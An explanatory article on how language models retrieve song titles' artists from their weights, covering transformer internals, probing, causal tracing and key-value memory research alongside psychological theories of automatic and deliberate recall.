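# How language models recall song titles, artists and other names: automatic and deliberate retrieval

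## What happens when a language model is asked who recorded a song?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models and can answer many factual questions, including who recorded a song, without looking anything up. Their answers are sometimes wrong, and a wrong artist's name reads as smoothly as the right one. It therefore matters how the model gets from the title to the name, where errors enter, and what could detect them before somebody relies on the answer.

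A language model asked "Who recorded 'Superstition'?" should answer Stevie Wonder, who released the song in 1972. It can output the name immediately, or it can first write other text, for instance that "Superstition" is a funk song with a well-known clavinet riff and the lead single from the album *Talking Book*. Text that a model generates before its answer is usually called thinking, a term that implies nothing about whether the model has a mind. An early way to get such text was to prompt for it. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (2022), for example, describes a scheme in which the model recites facts related to the question and then answers. Developers now also train models to produce this text without being prompted for it.

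Roughly, recall is deliberate when it goes through intermediate steps and automatic when it needs none. Some of these steps can happen inside the network, so a quick answer may still be deliberate.

### From the question to a name

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3 models have vocabularies of about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Developers usually build the vocabulary before training, using byte-pair encoding, a procedure that gives common words their own token and leaves rarer words in several pieces. These pieces often make little sense. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which the Llama-2 tokenizer cuts into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Capitalization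 also affects the split, so "Hawaii" takes two tokens and "hawaii" takes four. A song title can likewise be one token or many, and nobody could work out who Neil Young is from the meanings of "Neil" and "Young". The network has to combine the pieces before it can represent a particular song or singer.

The model also produces the answer one token at a time. "Stevie Wonder" normally takes at least two tokens, and after "Stevie" the text could still continue with "Nicks" or "Ray Vaughan". But the first token rules out nearly every other artist, and some experiments measure only that token. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) does this with the same song and singer. This method cannot distinguish between two artists whose names begin with the same token.

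To produce each token, the model makes one forward pass, a single run through all its layers. Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of network in which every token position has its own vector, a long list of numbers. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vector at a position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, first through an attention part and then through a feed-forward part, known as the MLP (for multi-layer perceptron). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the two steps as follows, leaving out some rescaling of the vectors:

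h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l. Since both parts only add to the stream, the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the layers added. Researchers can therefore ask how much a single part added towards "Stevie".

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes three smaller vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head multiplies the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. This allows a head to carry information from "Superstition" to the end of the question, where the answer has to begin. A head cannot carry information from a later word to an earlier one, so only the last position has access to the whole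 question, and word order matters. In "Who recorded 'Superstition'?" the verb comes before the title, so the vector at the title can already reflect that the question is about a recording. This isn't possible in the unfinished sentence "'Superstition' is a song by", where the relation comes after the title.

The MLP works on each position by itself. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, which gives a much longer vector, applies a function that suppresses some of the entries, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the original length:

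MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are the matrices, b₁ and b₂ are fixed offsets, and σ is the suppressing function, which in the original transformer sets negative numbers to zero. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which attention moves information between positions, while MLP layers transform it and often retrieve facts. This description is a useful start, but it doesn't specify which layers do what for a song title.

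After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program then either picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, the same question can yield different names. The program appends the token to the text and begins the next forward pass.

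In a direct answer, the model has to produce the first token of the artist's name in one forward pass, through a fixed number of layers. With thinking, every token the model writes becomes part of the text, and later passes can attend to it. Once the model has written "*Talking Book*", the title serves as a cue just as if the user had typed it, and a wrong album title would serve as a cue in the same way.

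### Facts in the weights

The numbers in all these matrices are the model's weights, or parameters. During training, an automatic procedure gradually adjusts them so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next in the training text. Training on articles, reviews and playlists that mention "Superstition" together with Stevie Wonder adjusts the weights so that one becomes more likely to follow the other. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, and they contain no table of songs that someone could read.

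Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights, without search or supplied documents. It includes title-artist pairs, the stored associations between songs' titles and the artists who recorded them. The standard test of parametric knowledge is the closed-book question, a term that goes back to *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020). The paper compares it to an exam that students take from memory, without books. In the open-book version, the model may consult documents. Experimenters can also run both versions and compare the results, as in *NanoKnow* (2026), where the supplied passages come from the model's own training data.

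A closed-book question works as a test of recall because the input does not contain the answer, so whatever produces "Stevie Wonder" has to come from the weights. *Neural Knowledge Bank for Pretrained Transformers* (2022) treats stored facts as necessary for doing well in this setting. That is reasonable for a long list of questions but too strong for a single one, because a model can guess the right artist from the title's language and style without having stored the pair. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the pair is missing either, since another wording of the question might have produced the right name. Anyone testing a commercial assistant this way also has to make sure its web search is off.

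When a model has not stored the pairing of a song and its artist, or fails to retrieve it, it still predicts a next token. Softmax always distributes the full probability over the vocabulary, so some token is always the most probable. After a question about who recorded a song, that token will often be the beginning of a musician's name, unless training has made an admission of ignorance more probable. The result is a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. The model typically names a real artist who never recorded the song, and sometimes a band that does not exist. Roberts and colleagues listed realistic-looking false answers among the drawbacks of closed-book systems. Another drawback they listed is that these systems, unlike open-book ones, do not indicate where an answer came from.

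### Behavioural and internal tests

Behavioural tests use only a model's input and output text. An experimenter can ask about one song in ten wordings, repeat the question a hundred times, allow or forbid thinking, or swap a hit for an obscure B-side, and then count the correct names. These tests are easy to run, and they work on models whose weights the developer keeps private. No other method shows how often the names are right in practice. However, behavioural tests don't show how the model arrived at a name. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs may carry out radically different computations. For example, two models might both answer "Stevie Wonder", even though one went directly from the title to the artist and the other went through the album.

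Internal tests examine activations, the vectors and other numbers that the network computes during a forward pass. Unlike the weights, activations differ from one question to the next. The simplest tool for reading them is the probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. Suppose an experimenter wants to know if the residual stream at the end of the question contains information about whether the performer is a solo artist or a band. She records the vector h at that point for several thousand songs, labels each song, and fits g(Wh + b), where the probe learns W and b, and g turns the result into a prediction. If the probe also does well on songs outside its training set, the activations contain that information.

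*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) discusses two reasons for caution here. The first is that the probe may have learned the task itself by memorising surface patterns in its examples. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which they assign the labels at random so that only memorising can help. The gap between the probe's accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones is called selectivity, and a small gap suggests that the probe may be memorising. The second, more serious reason is that researchers train the probe separately, after the model is finished, so its success does not show whether the model uses the information. The vector for "Superstition" may well contain the year 1972 even if no later layer uses it to produce the artist's name. Barez and colleagues describe such information as "leftover" from earlier processing.

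To show that a model uses a representation, an experimenter has to change the representation and see whether the output changes with it. Neither behavioural tests nor probes do this. In an ablation, the experimenter removes something: a whole attention head, an MLP layer, or a single direction in the residual stream. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) presents a version that starts from a property that a probe can read, such as a word's part of speech, and deletes it. If the property corresponds to one direction w, the deletion amounts to

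h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which leaves the vector as it was except for its component along w. If the model now gets more names wrong, the deleted information probably contributed to the right ones.

The other common intervention is activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on "Who recorded 'Thriller'?", saves an activation, such as one from the middle layers, and inserts it at the same place while the model processes the question about "Superstition". If the output shifts from Stevie Wonder to Michael Jackson, the inserted activation carried information about the song or its artist that the later layers use.

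Interventions also have weaknesses. Information may still matter even if ablating it changes nothing, because the network can hold a second copy elsewhere or reach the same output by another route. If the output does change, the ablation may have damaged other information too. The result of a swap depends on the layer and position the experimenter chose, and a successful swap identifies one route to the answer without ruling out others. These tests also require access to the inside of the model, so outside researchers run them mostly on models with public weights, which are often smaller than the ones people use every day.

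### Why songs, and what complicates them

Title-artist pairs suit these experiments because they are arbitrary. A model can work out the sum of two numbers that it has never seen together, but it can't work out from the word "Superstition" that the artist is Stevie Wonder. There are also many thousands of possible answers, so blind guessing almost never succeeds, and a high score is hard to explain without stored pairs. Some guesses are better than blind, since a Spanish title or a date in the 1960s rules out many artists, and "The Beatles" is more likely to be right than most names. Some titles are also less arbitrary than others. Hachmeier and Jäschke (2024), in *A Benchmark and Robustness Study of In-Context-Learning with Large Language Models*, note that names of classical works, such as "Symphony No. 5", follow a pattern that pop titles lack.

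Songs also differ enormously in fame, so researchers can compare facts that occur very often in a model's training text with facts that hardly occur at all. This frequency is what popularity means here. Developers seldom publish the training text, so researchers usually estimate popularity from substitutes such as page views or streaming figures. These measure the fame of the song or the artist, and a famous singer can have songs that hardly anyone writes about. Hachmeier and Jäschke instead estimate exposure from the model's answers to two questions. For "Yesterday", they ask who originally performed the song released in 1965, and who wrote the song that the Tomcats covered in 1966. Two right answers count as a pass. One right answer counts as a partial pass, as does naming an artist who performed any version of the song. For material that cannot be in GPT-4o-mini's training data, they use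 artists who released their first work in 2024, after that data ends. The two questions are a practical check, but using them to explain recall would be circular, because they infer exposure from the same answers that exposure should explain.

Strictly speaking, the question in the running example has several true answers. Beck, Bogert & Appice, a trio with the guitarist Jeff Beck, released their own "Superstition" in 1973, and the jazz organist Shirley Scott recorded the song on an album also called *Superstition*. Beck had also recorded "I Ain't Superstitious" in 1968, a song that Willie Dixon wrote and Howlin' Wolf recorded first. If a model answers "Jeff Beck", it may have retrieved a true fact about a cover version or mixed up two similar titles, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which. A model that confuses songwriters with performers would answer "Willie Dixon" for "I Ain't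 Superstitious" but would still get the name right for "Superstition", because Stevie Wonder both wrote and sang it.

Experimenters deal with this mostly by choosing and wording their questions carefully. Yang and colleagues write each fact as a triplet, such as (Superstition, singer, Stevie Wonder), and keep only cases with a single answer or one that is clearly the best known. Hachmeier and Jäschke add the year and ask for the original performer. Scoring also needs care, because artists go by more than one name. When Roberts and colleagues' model answered a question about an actress with "Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew", the automatic scorer marked it wrong because the reference answer was "Kate Mulgrew".

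## What would count as automatic retrieval, and what as deliberate?

Psychologists distinguished automatic from deliberate recall in people long before anyone applied the distinction to language models. Someone who grew up with "Superstition" reads the title and thinks of Stevie Wonder, while someone who half remembers the song may have to think of the riff, then the decade, and then go through the Motown singers they know. Psychologists disagreed about how to define this difference, and the same disagreements arise when researchers test models.

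### Definitions from psychology

The best-known version of the distinction comes from Shiffrin and Schneider's *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (1977), which describes memory as a large network of nodes, most of them inactive at any moment. An automatic process is a sequence of nodes that nearly always becomes active in response to a particular input, without needing the person's attention or control. A controlled process is a temporary sequence that needs the person's attention each time it runs. People can set up a controlled process quickly and change it easily, but they can usually run only one at a time. Automatic processes can run side by side, but they take a lot of practice to develop and are then hard to change.

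In one of their experiments, four people each memorised four consonants and then watched a rapid series of frames, each showing two letters for a fifth of a second. They had to respond when one of the four appeared. For each person, the targets always came from one half of the alphabet and the other letters from the other half. Over 1,500 trials the detection rate rose from just over 50% to about 90%, and the participants said they had stopped rehearsing the letters. Then the experimenters swapped the two halves. The detection rate fell well below its starting level, and the participants needed about 2,100 trials to get back to 90%, compared with about 900 the first time. The trained response apparently kept operating even though it now hindered them.

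This experiment was about spotting letters, but Shiffrin and Schneider apply the same distinction to long-term memory. Whatever is active in memory automatically activates information associated with it. A person can also run a controlled search by thinking of a cue, looking through the associated information it activates, and deciding whether to stop or try another cue. Thinking of *Talking Book* to try to recall the singer's name is a controlled search, although the step from the album to whatever comes to mind is automatic.

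Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, defines automaticity more narrowly, as retrieving a past solution from memory in a single step. His example is a child who first adds small numbers by counting and later simply knows the sums. Each encounter with a problem leaves its own trace in memory, and with more traces the answer tends to arrive sooner. The time a task takes falls with practice roughly as

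RT = a + b N⁻ᶜ

where N is the number of practice trials, a is the shortest time possible, b is how much there is to gain, and c is the rate of learning. Logan also assumes that retrieval is unavoidable. Attending to something is enough to trigger retrieval of whatever went with it before, even if the retrieval sometimes fails. Part of his evidence is the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the colour of the ink when the printed word spells a different colour.

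In 1975 Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus elaborated Ross Quillian's 1967 model of memory, now known as spreading activation. In this model, retrieving a concept means activating it. The activation spreads to related concepts, and whatever remains there makes them easier to retrieve. This would explain why people respond faster to "doctor" after "nurse" than after "carrot". Activation can also pass through a word that people haven't been shown. McNamara and Altarriba (1988), in *Depth of spreading activation revisited*, studied how "lion" speeds up responses to "stripes", presumably by way of "tiger".

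Sometimes a stored word doesn't come at the first attempt. In *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon* (1966), Brown and McNeill read the definitions of 49 rare words to 56 students and recorded 360 cases in which a student felt sure of knowing the word but could not produce it. In the 233 cases where they could check the answer, students guessed the first letter correctly 57% of the time. The definition of "sextant" brought up "compass", which has a similar meaning, but also "secant" and "sextet", which only sound similar. Brown and McNeill suggest that a first search by meaning finds an incomplete entry, perhaps only an initial "s", a final "t" and two syllables. A second search using these features brings up similar-sounding words, whose letters can help complete the entry. In their model, someone whose stored definition of "compass" is vague enough to match will confidently accept the wrong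 word and stop looking.

Failing to answer at once is therefore poor evidence that the memory is missing. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compares the tip-of-the-tongue state with cases where a language model has stored a fact but gets it right only when it thinks before answering.

### Four tests for a language model

These definitions refer to attention, effort and practice, which have no straightforward counterpart in a language model answering a question. But they suggest four things an experimenter can test.

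**The name comes without written steps.** To test this, the experimenter turns thinking off, asks for the name alone, and checks that the model wrote nothing before it. This is easy with most models, but it only rules out written steps. The forward pass that produces "Stevie" may contain steps of its own.

**The name becomes active even when nobody asked for it.** This follows from Logan's assumption that retrieval is unavoidable. An experimenter could ask the model to translate the song title "Superstition" into French and use a probe to check whether its activations encode the singer's identity. In a behavioural version, similar to the "nurse" and "doctor" experiments, the experimenter mentions the title in passing, later asks the model to name any musician, and checks whether Stevie Wonder comes up more often than after a different title. The text has to make clear that "Superstition"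 is a song, because otherwise the model may process it as an ordinary noun.

**Retrieval would count as automatic if the model still produced the name after the intermediate concepts it could report were removed.** For "Superstition", these concepts might be "funk", "Motown" or the album, *Talking Book*. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the J-lens, a tool that could find them by listing the words that an activation disposes a model to say. The paper uses "automatic" for processing outside the set of representations that the lens picks out. The basic lens covers only single-token concepts, so it could miss *Talking Book*. The experimenter also has to leave the answer, "Stevie", in place, because removing a word the model is about to say would spoil the output however the model had retrieved the name.

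**Extra computation does not improve recall.** An experimenter can test this by asking about the same songs with and without thinking and comparing the scores. If the name was available from the start, thinking should add little. The comparison is informative only for songs whose artist the model has stored but does not always name. Thinking can't improve the score on songs the model always gets right, and it can't help the model recall the artist of a song that was absent from its training data.

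The tests can disagree. A model may answer "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" without writing anything first, and still depend on an internal representation of Stevie Wonder. Its retrieval would be automatic by the test for written steps, but not by the test in which the experimenter removes that representation. Similarly, psychologists would normally call the path from "lion" to "stripes" automatic, although it goes through "tiger", a concept that people can easily name. Removing reportable concepts is thus a stricter test than Shiffrin and Schneider's definition, which allows an automatic sequence to have several steps, and is closer to Logan's definition, which allows only one.

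A model that always gives a name when asked may not retrieve it when nobody asks. It might collect information about a song as soon as it reads the title, but select the performer only when a question calls for one. The title might also weakly activate the right name, yet the model could still give the wrong one when asked because another name scores higher.

Comparing scores with and without thinking doesn't show whether a model recalls a song's artist automatically or deliberately on a given attempt, because each score covers many attempts. Suppose a model names Stevie Wonder in six out of ten attempts without thinking and in nine out of ten with it. Thinking helps, but the model still gave six correct answers without written steps. Logan describes the same mixture in people, who early in practice remember the answer on some trials and calculate it on others. "Automatic" therefore best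 describes a single act of recall, and an experimenter who wants to describe a song should report how often the model recalls its artist automatically.

Automatic retrieval is recall that needs neither written intermediate steps nor intermediate concepts the model could report. Two of the four tests carry more weight because they check this definition directly. They are whether the model can answer without writing steps first, and whether recall survives when those concepts are removed. We would also expect automatic retrieval to activate without being asked for and not to improve with thinking. If either of these is absent, the case deserves a closer look, but automatic retrieval isn't ruled out.

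### Retrieval or inference

A model might write that "Superstition" is on *Talking Book*, that *Talking Book* is a Stevie Wonder album, and that the singer is therefore Stevie Wonder. The model may have stored the title-artist pair and needed the album as a cue to reach it, which is deliberate retrieval, or it may have stored no such pair and inferred the singer from the other two facts. The inference depends on both facts being correct, and the same reasoning would fail for a song on a film soundtrack with many performers.

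The experimenter can't tell from the written text which of the two happened, and so needs separate evidence that the model has stored the pair. Calderon and colleagues get it by giving the model a passage from Wikipedia that breaks off just before the name, or the same passage with a question at the end. They keep thinking off for this check, because otherwise the model might work out the name instead of remembering it. If the model passes the check but can answer ordinary questions about the fact only with thinking, they call the result recall with thinking. If it fails the check and still answers correctly with thinking, they call it inference without encoding. They consider such inference less reliable and warn that depending on it may promote hallucinations. They also acknowledge that the model may have stored some of these facts and the check missed them.

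This classification applies to facts, so it may not show how the model reached any single answer. A model that has stored the song-singer pair could still infer the singer from the album. To test this, an experimenter could change the album in the model's written steps to *Thriller* and let it continue. If it still answers "Stevie Wonder", it had another way to get the name. If it switches to Michael Jackson, the album influenced the answer. This wouldn't prove that the pair is missing, since a false statement in the text can override a stored fact.

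Inference can also happen without any writing. Calderon and colleagues' category of direct recall excludes written thinking, but a model whose answer falls in that category may still have used the album as an unwritten intermediate step.

### Hard cases

The rock band Fall Out Boy is known for very long, joking song titles. A model that reads an unfamiliar title of this kind may answer "Fall Out Boy" at once. It writes no steps, may not need any concept it could report, and may not do better by thinking. This suggests an automatic process, but the model has no title-artist pair to retrieve and is quickly inferring the artist from the style, even when the answer is right. Logan expects automatic performance to depend on the particular items a person has practised and to transfer poorly to new ones, which suggests a way to detect such cases. If a model also answers "Fall Out Boy" to titles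 that the experimenter has made up in the same style, its correct answers to real titles are weak evidence of stored pairs.

A model may have stored several correct artists for a much-covered song. Leonard Cohen released "Hallelujah" in 1984, and Jeff Buckley recorded it for his 1994 album *Grace*. If the question mentions *Grace*, the answer should be Buckley. Retrieval that uses this context may still be automatic. Shiffrin and Schneider count the general situation as part of the input to an automatic process. In their example, a red light makes a driver brake and a pedestrian stop or look at the traffic. They also expect one cue to become associated with two pieces of information if people learn both, as long as these don't call for conflicting actions. So "Hallelujah" can activate both Cohen and Buckley, and *Grace* can favour one of them, without any reportable step in between. If the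 model has to list the recordings with their dates and pick one, the retrieval is deliberate.

Covers also complicate the comparison between answers with and without thinking. Thinking may help the model work out which recording the question is about, even if both names were available immediately, so the experimenter should specify the version before crediting thinking with better recall. Context can also mislead. Shiffrin and Schneider point out that related information makes an automatic process easier to trigger, even by the wrong input, so someone expecting "horse" may misread "house". Similarly, a conversation about Jeff Beck might make a model more likely to name him when the question is about Stevie Wonder's "Superstition".

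A request for a Stevie Wonder song with a one-word title requires a search from artist to song, rather than from song to artist. The model could write out his albums, recall some tracks from each, and stop at "Superstition". Shiffrin and Schneider describe people doing something similar when they look for a flower, a country or a first name whose fourth letter is "u". They think of members of each category and check them one by one. This kind of search is deliberate retrieval, even though the model may recall each album's tracks automatically. Unlike a direct answer, it can fail because the person chooses a poor cue, returns to the same cue without learning anything new, or gives up too early.

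Such a search may not be visible. Shiffrin and Schneider call some controlled processes "veiled" because they happen too quickly for people to notice. If a model compared several candidates within one forward pass, turning thinking off would not reveal the comparison. Removing reportable concepts might reveal it, if the candidates are among the words the J-lens can detect.

A memorised chain of reasoning is harder to classify. Suppose a model has seen the sequence "Superstition", *Talking Book*, Stevie Wonder so often that it writes all three whenever someone asks about the song. The text looks like deliberate reasoning, but the model may be reciting it. Many people similarly have to recite part of the alphabet to work out which letter comes before "S". Each step is automatic, but they can't reach the answer without reciting.

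We can check by asking the model for the name alone. If the model still gives it, the album was unnecessary on that occasion, and we learn little from the written chain about how the model can retrieve the name. If the model fails without the album, the retrieval is deliberate, even if the model has learned the chain well. This classification only partly conflicts with Shiffrin and Schneider's terminology, because they stress that controlled processes often start automatic ones and that complex tasks such as reading involve a continuing mixture of the two.

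### Two objections

One objection is that the distinction has no basis in how a language model works. The model computes every token with the same weights and layers, whether it is naming a singer or writing the fifth step of an argument. On this view, "automatic" and "deliberate" are just names for shorter and longer stretches of a single process.

A model uses the same layers and the same basic operation for every answer, but the answers can depend on different things, just as a calculator uses the same circuits to display a stored number and to compute a sum. An experimenter can test for this difference by changing the album in the written steps, or removing a concept from the activations, and checking whether the name changes. If one answer changes and another does not, they depend on different things.

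The objection is right that this difference can come in degrees. In Logan's theory, memory and calculation race each other, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. Within a transformer's forward pass, the layers instead all add to the same residual stream, so a direct association with the title and a detour through the album can both raise the score of "Stevie". Removing the album might then lower the probability of the right name from 90% to 60%. An experimenter who finds this should report the drop, because calling the answer either automatic or deliberate would leave out the contribution of one route.

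The other objection is that the words themselves can mislead. In people, "automatic" suggests that a process is quick, effortless, unintentional, unconscious and the product of practice, because these properties often occur together. A reader who hears that a model retrieves a name automatically may assume all of them, but several don't carry over. Each forward pass goes through the same number of layers, so Logan's formula for shrinking response times has no counterpart when a trained model answers with a single token. A transformer's attention heads have little in common with the limited attention that Shiffrin and Schneider meant, apart from the name. Logan's traces build up whenever a person attends to something, whereas a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it.

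The tip-of-the-tongue comparison has the same weakness. *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States* (Cleary and Schwartz, 2025) defines the state as the subjective feeling that one can or will remember something. When a model names the singer only after thinking, that isn't evidence of such a feeling.

We can define the terms by what experimenters can test and assume nothing further. In psychology, Logan rejects definitions that consist of lists of opposites, such as effortful and effortless, because he doubts that all non-automatic processes have anything in common. Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin, in *Automatic and Control Processing and Attention*, suggest defining automatic processing by capacity limits and control alone. Even in tip-of-the-tongue states, what people feel they know can differ from what they have stored in memory. In *What does a person in a "TOT"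 state know...*, Koriat and Lieblich (1974) used a modified version of Brown and McNeill's procedure and found that people could identify parts of a word that they said they didn't know at all.

*Verbalizable Representations* takes a similar approach to conscious access. It compares what certain representations do in a model with what consciously accessible information does in people, takes no position on subjective experience, and lists differences between a transformer and the brain. Even with the terms restricted in this way, every further property has to be tested separately. For example, Shiffrin and Schneider's participants needed more than twice as much practice to relearn the letter task as to learn it, but this doesn't show that a name a model retrieves automatically is hard to change or likely to be correct.

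## How does a model get from a title to an artist in a single forward pass?

When a model completes "'Superstition' was recorded by" with "Stevie", it gets from the title to the start of the artist's name in a single forward pass. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps in this kind of recall, applied here to the song. First, the network combines the title's tokens at the last token of the title, where MLPs in the early and middle layers add information associated with the song. The words "was recorded by" then change the vector at the final position, where the answer has to begin. In later layers, attention heads at the final position extract the artist from the information at the title.

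The experiments behind this account used prompts about general facts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". The researchers tested about 1,200 prompts on each of two models, GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters). Both models are old and very small compared with current ones. They kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, so the account describes successful recall and may not hold when the model gets the name wrong.

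### Causal tracing

The evidence that the end of the title matters starts with Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs of the same prompt, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run the model predicts "Seattle", and the experimenter saves every activation. In the corrupted run she adds random noise to the input vectors of the tokens in "The Space Needle", so the model loses much of the information about which building the sentence is about. The last run has the same noise, but she puts back one saved vector, at one position and one layer. The effect of that vector is

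IE = P(Seattle | noise, one vector restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

where IE stands for indirect effect. If restoring a single vector brings the answer back, that vector carries enough information about the building for the later layers to use.

Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. Restoring vectors just before the answer also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them. Meng and colleagues recovered up to 6.6 points by restoring only the MLP outputs at the last subject token, compared with 1.6 points by restoring only the attention outputs there.

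Meng and colleagues also restored a vector while forcing the later MLPs at that position to keep their outputs from the corrupted run. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of it. So a clean vector early in the network helps mainly because the middle MLPs can still process it. The researchers concluded that these MLPs take in a representation of the subject and output stored facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the sentence.

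For a song, the important step would then happen at the last token of the title, the only title token that can attend to all the others.

### The MLP as a key-value memory

An MLP can store associations because of how its two matrices work together. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the layer as

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

This is the MLP formula from the first section without the offsets. The rows of K, which are the rows of W₁, are called keys, and the rows of V, which are the columns of W₂, are called values. With one term per key, the same formula reads

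FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

The layer compares the incoming vector x with every key and adds up the values, each weighted by how well its key matches. These keys and values are separate from those in attention heads. In the simplest case, one key would match the vector for "Superstition" and its value would raise the score of "Stevie".

To find out what real keys respond to, the researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer. For each key, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training text that activated it most. Graduate students looked for patterns in these examples and found at least one for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as texts ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers they were more often topics, such as television shows. In the upper layers, the token that a value favoured most was also the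 actual next token in its key's strongest example in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% for a random token.

In real layers, however, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the keys, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every value. A song's artist is therefore more likely to come from many small contributions than from one entry. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the formula, including the offsets, and presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of it.

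Meng and colleagues treat the whole second matrix W as the memory, with no special role for individual keys. It stores many pairs at once if Wk ≈ v holds for each pair of a key vector k and a value vector v. This suggests a way to write in a new fact:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Here k\* is the key for the subject, C summarises the keys that normally occur, and Λ grows with the difference between the desired value v\* and the value the matrix currently returns for k\*. The formula gives the change that makes the matrix return v\* while disturbing other key-value pairs as little as possible. To attribute "Superstition" to Michael Jackson, an experimenter would compute k\* at the last token of the title, averaging it over several contexts, and search for a v\* that makes the model answer "Michael". In a test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time after such an edit,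 up from 22.2% before.

The edits show that changing one MLP layer is enough to change an answer, but not that the original fact was in that layer. Geva and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Peter Hase and others, who changed stored facts by editing layers other than those where localisation methods had placed them.

### From the title to the artist

Causal tracing shows where information about the subject is important, but not what it is. To find out, Geva and colleagues multiplied the vector at the last subject token by the matrix that normally produces the scores for the next token, and read off the 50 tokens with the highest scores. For the composer Ferruccio Busoni, GPT-J's list included "music", "piano", "composition" and "violin". They then counted how many of the 50 tokens also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers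 to nearly 50%. It was 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the subject's input vectors.

This measure counts related words even if they aren't correct attributes. For "Superstition", the name of another Motown singer might count too, not just "Wonder". The measure still shows that the layers add a lot of relevant material. To find which parts add it, the researchers switched off the MLPs at the last subject token for ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2, and the share fell by about 88%. Switching off attention in the same way lowered it by less than 30%.

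To follow the information from there to the end of the sentence, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the final position to chosen earlier positions. They set those attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives the positions a weight of zero. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information could get around a single blocked layer. Blocking the words outside the subject reduced the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject reduced it by up to 60%, and the effect peaked in later layers. In "'Superstition' was recorded by", the final position would thus receive information about the relation, "was recorded by", before information about the song. They found the same order in prompts that put the relation before the subject.

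Finally, they examined what each attention layer adds to the vector at the final position. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the top token of at least one of these additions was the model's eventual answer, compared with 31.3% for the MLPs. The rate for attention fell to 30.2% when the researchers blocked attention to the subject. It fell by up to half when they replaced the subject's vectors with versions from earlier layers, so the attention heads depend on what the MLPs have added.

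The heads can pick out an answer that isn't the most prominent item in the subject's vector. The eventual answer ranked about 1,000th there on average, in a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, but first in the attention layer's output. Some heads also seem to store facts. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of a single head already linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. The attention heads may therefore store part of a title-artist pair, even though the MLPs do most of the processing at the title.

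This result also bears on whether recall is automatic. The request comes after the title here, so any trace of Stevie Wonder at the title appears before the model has been asked for the artist. But if his name ranks 1,000th, we would hardly say that the model has already retrieved it. The title seems to activate a lot of loosely sorted information, and the artist stands out only after the model reads the request.

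### A single matrix for "recorded by"

Some of this selection may be quite simple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked if one matrix per relation could replace everything that happens between the subject's vector s in a middle layer and the final vector o, from which the model reads its answer:

o ≈ βWs + b

They computed W by averaging the Jacobian over eight examples of the relation. The Jacobian is a table of how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. This method tends to underestimate the size of the changes, so the factor β compensates for that. If the approximation worked for songs, the same W and b would turn the vector for "Superstition" into one that yields "Stevie", and the vector for "Thriller" into one that yields "Michael".

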